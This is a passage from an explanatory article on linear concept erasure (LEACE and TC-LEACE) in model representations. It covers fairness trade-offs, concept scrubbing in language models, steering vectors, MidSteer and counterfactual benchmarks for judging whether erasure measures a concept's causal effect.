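For a binary attribute, the method shifts each example according to its true label, by the full difference between the concept groups' averages. When the concept and the task are associated, part of that difference comes from the task. In the two-dimensional example, the overall difference is (2, 0), but the difference within each task group is (1.25, −0.94). Subtracting (2, 0) therefore leaves a difference of (−0.75, −0.94) in every task group. A shift based on the true label can also leave nonlinear traces of that label, as oracle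 LEACE does. The example doesn't show that the method failed for sex or race in the data of Weber and colleagues, where the association with the task may be much weaker.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The hospital data have only one pair of labels, and the two are strongly associated. To see how the strength of the association matters, He and colleagues used pairs of facial attributes from the celebrity photographs, with one as the task and the other as the concept. They chose 100 pairs in advance, and 85 of these had enough images in all four combinations of the two attributes. The absolute difference in the share of task positives between the two concept groups ranged from 0 to 0.684, and was largest with smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the concept.

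After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900 for each of the four image models. Attackers kept at least 91.5% of the advantage over chance that they had within task groups before erasure. Most of the remaining advantage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of these models, a linear attacker that knew the task label averaged 0.579, rising to 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

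As expected, inference over the whole population overestimated conditional leakage more when the association was stronger. The average gap was only 0.003, and even in the top third of pairs it was 0.008 to 0.010. The strongest pair accounted for about half of the measured trend.

Task performance followed the theory more closely. Suppose a linear score separates task positives from task negatives by Δ standard deviations within each concept group, and the concept groups' shares of task positives differ by β. If β is positive, linear guardedness reduces the separation between task positives with the concept and task negatives without it to (1 − β)Δ. With Gaussian scores, the AUROC for these comparisons becomes

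Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

In the two-dimensional example, Δ is 2 and β is 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.71 for comparisons that follow the association, which make up 64% of all comparisons between task positives and task negatives. It is 0.92 between examples of the same concept group. Comparisons that go against the association become easier, with an AUROC of 0.99, but they make up only 4% of the total.

He and colleagues used this model to predict the loss for each pair of attributes from the embeddings before erasure. Their predictions for the comparisons between concept groups were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. For the chest X-rays, where erasure was less complete on new patients, the model predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128. A hospital could therefore estimate roughly how much linear classifiers would lose from global erasure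 before deciding to use it.

The researchers' main prediction about TC-LEACE was that it would reduce this loss for linear classifiers, averaged over all 85 pairs. This prediction failed its formal test on the photographs. The loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014, depending on the model, to between 0.004 and 0.007, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.039. But the researchers had planned twelve tests, and with so many, some may look significant by chance. The Holm correction, which allows for this, raised the p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109, above the limit of 0.05.

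The failure is probably due more to the choice of pairs than to the method, since TC-LEACE has little to improve when the association is weak. In the top third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third, it made almost no difference. In the bottom third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, by at most 0.0009, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. However, the division into thirds was descriptive and not part of the formal test. The test also used only 356 of the 1,000 planned resamples, because the others left too few images in some groups.

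For chest X-rays, all the formal tests succeeded, but the researchers had already explored those data before they fixed their analysis plan. The test on new patients is also fragile because each test set contained just 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. Those images determine about half of the conditional AUROC, since each is paired with every image that shows neither. The work is a recent preprint, covers only binary labels, and offers no nonlinear eraser for use within task groups. The proof doesn't depend on any of this, but the size of the benefit in medicine was estimated from only one concept, one diagnosis and one hospital.

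### Choosing between the two targets

Fairness researchers have long faced the same choice. Linear guardedness over the whole population corresponds to demographic (or statistical) parity, under which a classifier's predictions are independent of a protected attribute. As Kleindessner and colleagues point out, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity cannot be perfectly accurate if the outcome is more common in one group than in another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed equalized odds instead, under which predictions may depend on the attribute, but only through the true outcome. TC-LEACE is the linear counterpart of equalized odds.

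For the hospital, erasing within task groups is better because no eraser can stop recipients from guessing about tubes once they have a diagnosis. Global erasure would make linear detection much worse and wouldn't reduce what the embeddings add to the diagnosis. He and colleagues suggest that the same applies to erasing race or sex from medical embeddings, where it could suppress real differences in how common a disease is.

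This argument depends on the recipients being entitled to everything the task label implies. Stadler and colleagues warn that even fundamental leakage can lead to harmful inferences that people didn't expect when they agreed to share their data. A patient who accepts that a laboratory will learn of a collapsed lung may not realise that this raises the estimated chance of a tube from 7% to 39%. If that inference is unacceptable, TC-LEACE is the wrong tool, because it is designed to preserve the information that allows the inference. LEACE isn't enough either if the recipients will receive the diagnosis or train a neural network to predict it. The hospital would then have to withhold the task information or restrict who can use it.

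Protecting one attribute also doesn't protect the others. Stadler and colleagues prove that if the input never determines the task label with certainty, a representation useful for the task must reveal something beyond the label about some attribute. The more useful it is, the more it must reveal. TC-LEACE is consistent with this result because it addresses only the attribute its users choose, but they can't conclude that the erased embeddings contain only the diagnosis.

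Global erasure makes more sense when the association between the concept and the task is the problem. Suppose a company wants to predict who will be a good employee, using labels from managers who rated men more generously. Erasing gender within each rating group would treat the ratings as correct and preserve the average difference they create between men and women. Linear guardedness over all applicants removes that difference from every linear score, but the scores then predict the biased ratings less accurately.

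Global erasure with LEACE is also more practical when the representation's future use is unknown, because TC-LEACE needs a task label and guarantees nothing for other tasks. If the task is known but only weakly associated with the concept, LEACE removes little task information. It needs only concept labels and estimates one direction from all the examples, while TC-LEACE estimates one in each task group.

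## Whether erasing a concept stops a network from using it

A hospital may erase a concept from embeddings before releasing them, to limit what other people can learn from them. Researchers also erase concepts inside a working model. They edit the representations at one layer, run the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and see how the output changes. If the output gets worse, they may conclude that the model relied on the concept. They may also erase a concept to stop the model from using it. LEACE doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is correct or that the later layers can't use the concept, because its theorem covers only linear predictors at the edited layer.

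### Why later layers can recover the concept

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to them. After LEACE, each weighted sum has the same average in both concept groups, but the nonlinear function can make the averages differ again.

In one version of the two-dimensional example, x₂ averages zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 3 with the concept and 1 without it. After erasure, the vectors depend only on x₂. Many networks use a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to x₂, this function gives averages of 1.20 with the concept and 0.40 without it, so a linear probe can detect the concept again one layer later.

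A network can also work out a concept from other features. Suppose an eraser gives nouns and verbs the same average vector. The vector for "kitchen" may still identify the word, so a later layer can treat it as a noun. Erasing 18 parts of speech removes only 17 directions, which leaves many others for telling words apart.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, can also recover an erased concept from elsewhere in the text. It has a separate vector for each token, and its attention mechanism copies information between these vectors. If researchers erase a concept at one position, the next layer can copy it from another. Even erasing each token's own part of speech at every position may not be enough, because the vector for "the" can also encode that a noun is likely to follow.

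A network's later layers were trained on unedited vectors, so they may not respond to traces of an erased concept that a newly trained classifier would find. Determining whether a particular network uses those traces requires experiments on its output.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses the concepts it encodes. They removed concepts from a model's representations with INLP and measured how much worse the model became at predicting hidden words in a sentence.

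*LEACE* repeats this test on BERT with 18 parts of speech. The researchers erased part-of-speech information from the vectors of one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers and measured the accuracy and loss of the word predictions. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed only 17.

INLP did the most damage at layer 6, halfway through the network. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, the second to last. *LEACE* concludes that BERT's reliance on parts of speech is concentrated in layer 11, because INLP deleted 360 dimensions and the effect of deleting that many is hard to attribute to a single concept. The random control deleted only 18 dimensions, so it was a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP. Linear probes, however, detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

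Another possible explanation for the peak at layer 11 is that BERT also uses parts of speech at earlier layers but recovers them after an early erasure. After an erasure at layer 11, it has almost no layers left in which to recover them. Erasing at one layer at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Concept scrubbing

One response is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable for this because it damages each layer so much that the model's output turns into gibberish. With LEACE, the procedure is:

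1. Convert the fitting texts into the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their concept labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the vectors.
4. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the input to the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer, and keep all the erasers.

The order in which researchers fit the erasers matters because an edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer. If they fitted all the erasers to the unedited model and then applied them together, the later ones could delete the wrong directions.

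Suppose a layer in the example with unequal spreads outputs x₁ and the absolute value of x₂. In the unedited model, the groups' average outputs differ by (2, 1.60), so an eraser fitted to that model deletes this direction. But if an orthogonal projection has already removed x₁ at the previous layer, the averages differ by (0, 1.60). Deleting the direction (2, 1.60) then leaves a difference of (−0.78, 0.98), which is 78% as long as the difference before deletion. An eraser fitted after the first edit would delete the direction of the second output and leave no difference.

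To fit the layers in order, the researchers stored every vector from one layer to compute the next, which took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the vectors for each layer avoids this storage, but the computing time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Damage that looks like reliance

*LEACE* used concept scrubbing to erase part-of-speech information from seven 2023 language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. A separate program labelled each word's part of speech. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the error from guessing each token by its overall frequency alone.

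| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

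The researchers saw this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. But the size of the effect depends on the eraser. In LLaMA 7B, the error is 1.51 bits higher after SAL than after LEACE. Both erasers remove the same linear information, so the difference must come from other damage. SAL ignores correlations between coordinates, and because it lacks LEACE's constant term, it can also shift the average vector. Someone who used only SAL would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

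The same reasoning casts doubt on some of the LEACE results. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information could still predict tokens from their frequencies. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models had higher error than they would have had by predicting from token frequencies alone, so their later layers must have malfunctioned on the edited vectors, beyond any loss of the concept. The LLaMA models' error stayed below that baseline, but the missing concept may not account for the whole increase.

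The random control is also weaker than it looks. In LLaMA 7B, 17 random directions out of 4,096 contain about 0.4% of the variance on average, and the directions that separate parts of speech probably contain much more. A stricter control would match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions.

Erasure can also mislead when it leaves the output unchanged. The model may not use the concept, or it may have recovered it from nonlinear traces. *LEACE* called for tests with concepts narrower than parts of speech, and for measures of whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

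### Steering along the mean difference

A related technique, steering, adds a vector to a model's representations to make a concept more or less prominent in its output. The vector is often the mean difference, multiplied by a number that sets the strength.

Adding the same vector to every point does not erase a concept. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting (2, 0) from every point moves the group centres from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). The centres are still 2 apart, so a new probe works as well as before. The network's output changes because the later layers have fixed weights and now receive shifted vectors. A projection moves points by different amounts, which brings the centres together.

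Steering and erasure nevertheless favour the same direction. In a blog post, EleutherAI considers someone who wants to steer a model but doesn't know how it uses the concept. The labels may also be wrong or describe something slightly different from what the model represents. For example, labels for true and false statements may reflect human misconceptions.

The argument assumes that the model computes a linear score β·x + α with unknown weights β, and that this score predicts the available labels better than any constant guess. The loss must be convex. It must also fall as the score rises for examples with the concept, and rise with the score for the others. Write δ for the mean difference. Then β·δ must be positive:

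1. Suppose β·δ were zero or negative. The average score of examples with the concept would then be no higher than that of the rest.
2. Replace each score with its group's average. As in the proof of linear guardedness, this doesn't raise the average loss.
3. Replace both group averages with the overall average. This cannot lower the scores of examples with the concept or raise the others, so again the loss doesn't rise.
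4. All scores are now equal, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption.

Adding δ to a representation therefore always raises the unknown score. The labels don't constrain the part of β perpendicular to δ, which could be large and point in either direction. If the steering vector has any component perpendicular to δ, adding it would lower the score for some possible β.

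In the two-dimensional example, a probe's weights are (1, −0.8). If the model's own weights are (1, 2), steering by adding (1, −0.8) changes its score by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, when the aim was to raise it. Adding (1, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference, raises the score by 1. If the model's weights matched the probe's, a vector along the probe's direction would raise the score more than one of the same length along the mean difference. The mean difference is the best choice only in the worst case, and even then the proof guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size.

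The proof doesn't cover nonlinear uses of the concept, and it applies only partly to erasure. Deleting δ stops any linear score from predicting the recorded labels better than a constant guess. But if the model uses a related concept that the labels describe imperfectly, it may still be able to use the part of that concept the labels miss.

### A common way to remove behaviour

To suppress an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, researchers often project out the steering vector instead of adding a multiple of it. If s is the mean difference scaled to length 1, the edit is x − (s·x)s, which is mean projection. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this edit is a special case of LEACE.

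The proof requires the representations to have mean zero and their coordinates to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Under these conditions, whitening changes nothing and LEACE's constant is zero, so the two edits are identical.

Representations inside real networks rarely meet these conditions. The projection still makes the group averages equal, but it changes the representations more than necessary. If the representations don't average to zero, the projection can also move the overall average, which LEACE leaves unchanged.

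Gaintseva and colleagues extend the theory to replacing one concept with another. Moving each point twice as far as the projection does reflects it, so in the example (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₁, x₂) and the group averages swap. Doubling LEACE's movement, which they call LEACE-Switch, gives (1.6x₂ − x₁, x₂). This also swaps the averages, but with a mean squared change of 5.44 instead of 8.

Both edits also work in reverse, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer avoids this by making the edited representations' covariance with the old concept equal to the original representations' covariance with the new concept. If the new concept is a constant, this covariance is zero and MidSteer is the same as LEACE.

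The researchers tested the three edits on SDXL, a text-to-image model. The first two columns measure how well the images match "motorcycle", and the last measures how much images of cows changed.

| Edit | Prompts for horses | Prompts for motorcycles | Change in images of cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

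Taking the covariance matrix into account greatly reduced the effect on cows and also reduced the effect on pigs and dogs, though images of legislators changed slightly more. Estimating the covariance matrix doesn't require concept labels, so the researchers could use 50,000 examples for it and only 1,000 to estimate the concept's direction.

MidSteer and the reflection method were also tested on replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 language model. At the highest strength in the main results, MidSteer reduced a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the score for unrelated concepts unchanged. At the same strength, the reflection method raised toxicity slightly to 0.380 and cut the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. Projecting or reflecting along a concept's direction can therefore damage a model considerably without producing the intended change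 in behaviour.

### Comparing erasure with counterfactual texts

The most direct way to test whether erasure measures a concept's effect on a model is to change the concept in the input and compare the results. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this. One of its datasets consists of artificial medical forum posts, from which the tested models predict the writer's disease.

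The researchers wrote equations that determine which symptoms each disease causes, with some random variation. GPT-4o, a language model, then wrote a post from the symptoms, a description of the writer and a template for the story. To produce a counterfactual, they changed one symptom, updated anything that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the post again with the same writer and template. They used settings that always give the same text for the same instructions. The difference between a model's predictions for the two posts is the effect of the symptom on that model.

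They compared this effect with estimates from several methods. For LEACE, the estimate was the change in the model's prediction after erasing the symptom from the post's representation. Matching methods instead used similar posts in which the symptom had the desired value. The best matching method measured similarity with a model trained to predict the disease.

| Method, disease data | Error (0 is perfect) | Effects in the right order (1 is perfect) |
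|---|---|---|
| Best matching method | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactuals edited by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The second score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the predicted probability of each disease. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so LEACE did no better than chance. LEACE was tested on three models and the other methods on five, so the averages are not fully comparable, but the gap between LEACE and the best matching method is large.

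LEACE did somewhat better at ranking symptoms by their average importance. For one of the models, DeBERTa, the three most important symptoms were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. LEACE's top three were the same, except with headache in place of facial pain.

One likely reason for the poor estimates is that erasing a symptom is different from changing an example so that it lacks the symptom. In the two-dimensional example, changing every example that has the concept to lack it would move the group's centre from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). LEACE moves it only to the overall average at (0, 0), so a linear classifier's score would show half the effect. If only 5% of examples had the concept, LEACE would move the centre 95% of the way. Symptoms that differ in how common they are could therefore be ranked in the wrong order of effect.

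Correlation between symptoms is another likely reason. Each disease causes several symptoms, so posts that mention a headache also differ from the rest in the other symptoms they mention. The mean difference for headache includes some of these differences, and LEACE deletes them too. The counterfactual post changes the headache but leaves the disease unchanged.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) use an example from grammar to illustrate the problem of correlation in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. If a text uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb still reveals the number even after removing the direction for singular and plural. Hiding the number completely would require erasing the verb as well. They therefore judge an eraser on artificial combinations of representations, in which the concept's part varies independently of the rest.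 By this measure, LEACE found a single direction that contained much of the information about whether English verbs were singular or plural.

Changing the concept's part of the representation instead of deleting it controlled whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but it didn't work for grammatical gender in French. On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactuals, this kind of intervention improved the effect estimates of both INLP and LEACE. This supports the view that deletion is a poor substitute for changing a concept.

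The *LIBERTy* test covers only LEACE, on one artificial dataset and three fairly small models trained for the task, and it doesn't test erasure at every layer. It is still much closer to a direct test of causal effect than measuring how much a model's predictions get worse.

### Edits as evidence of where a concept is stored

Researchers also use edits to locate concepts, and may conclude that part of a network encodes a concept if editing that part changes the relevant behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 language model. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens.

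One study built on an earlier method that uses probes to find the 16 attention heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers, then adds the mean difference between the true and false cases to those outputs. This edit made the model's answers more truthful. A similar edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

The researchers then replaced the mean difference with edits trained to make the model truthful. At the 16 chosen heads, these edits worked about as well as training all the heads, but trained edits at random heads were often just as effective. Even a single head could be enough. Five of 24 randomly picked heads each worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had scored highly with a probe. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage when the model had to rank given answers instead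 of writing its own.

A successful edit therefore shows that a location can influence a behaviour, but not that the model stores the concept there. Trained edits are much more flexible than LEACE, which can only remove a difference between group averages, so these results don't directly refute the finding about layer 11 in BERT. But the researchers' explanation for the earlier results also matters for erasure. The earlier method used the same data to choose the heads and compute the edits. Where a probe does badly, the estimated direction may be mostly noise, which alone could make the edit fail. LEACE likewise changes very little at a layer where the concept groups have similar averages, so if the output stays the same, the layer may still encode the concept nonlinearly.
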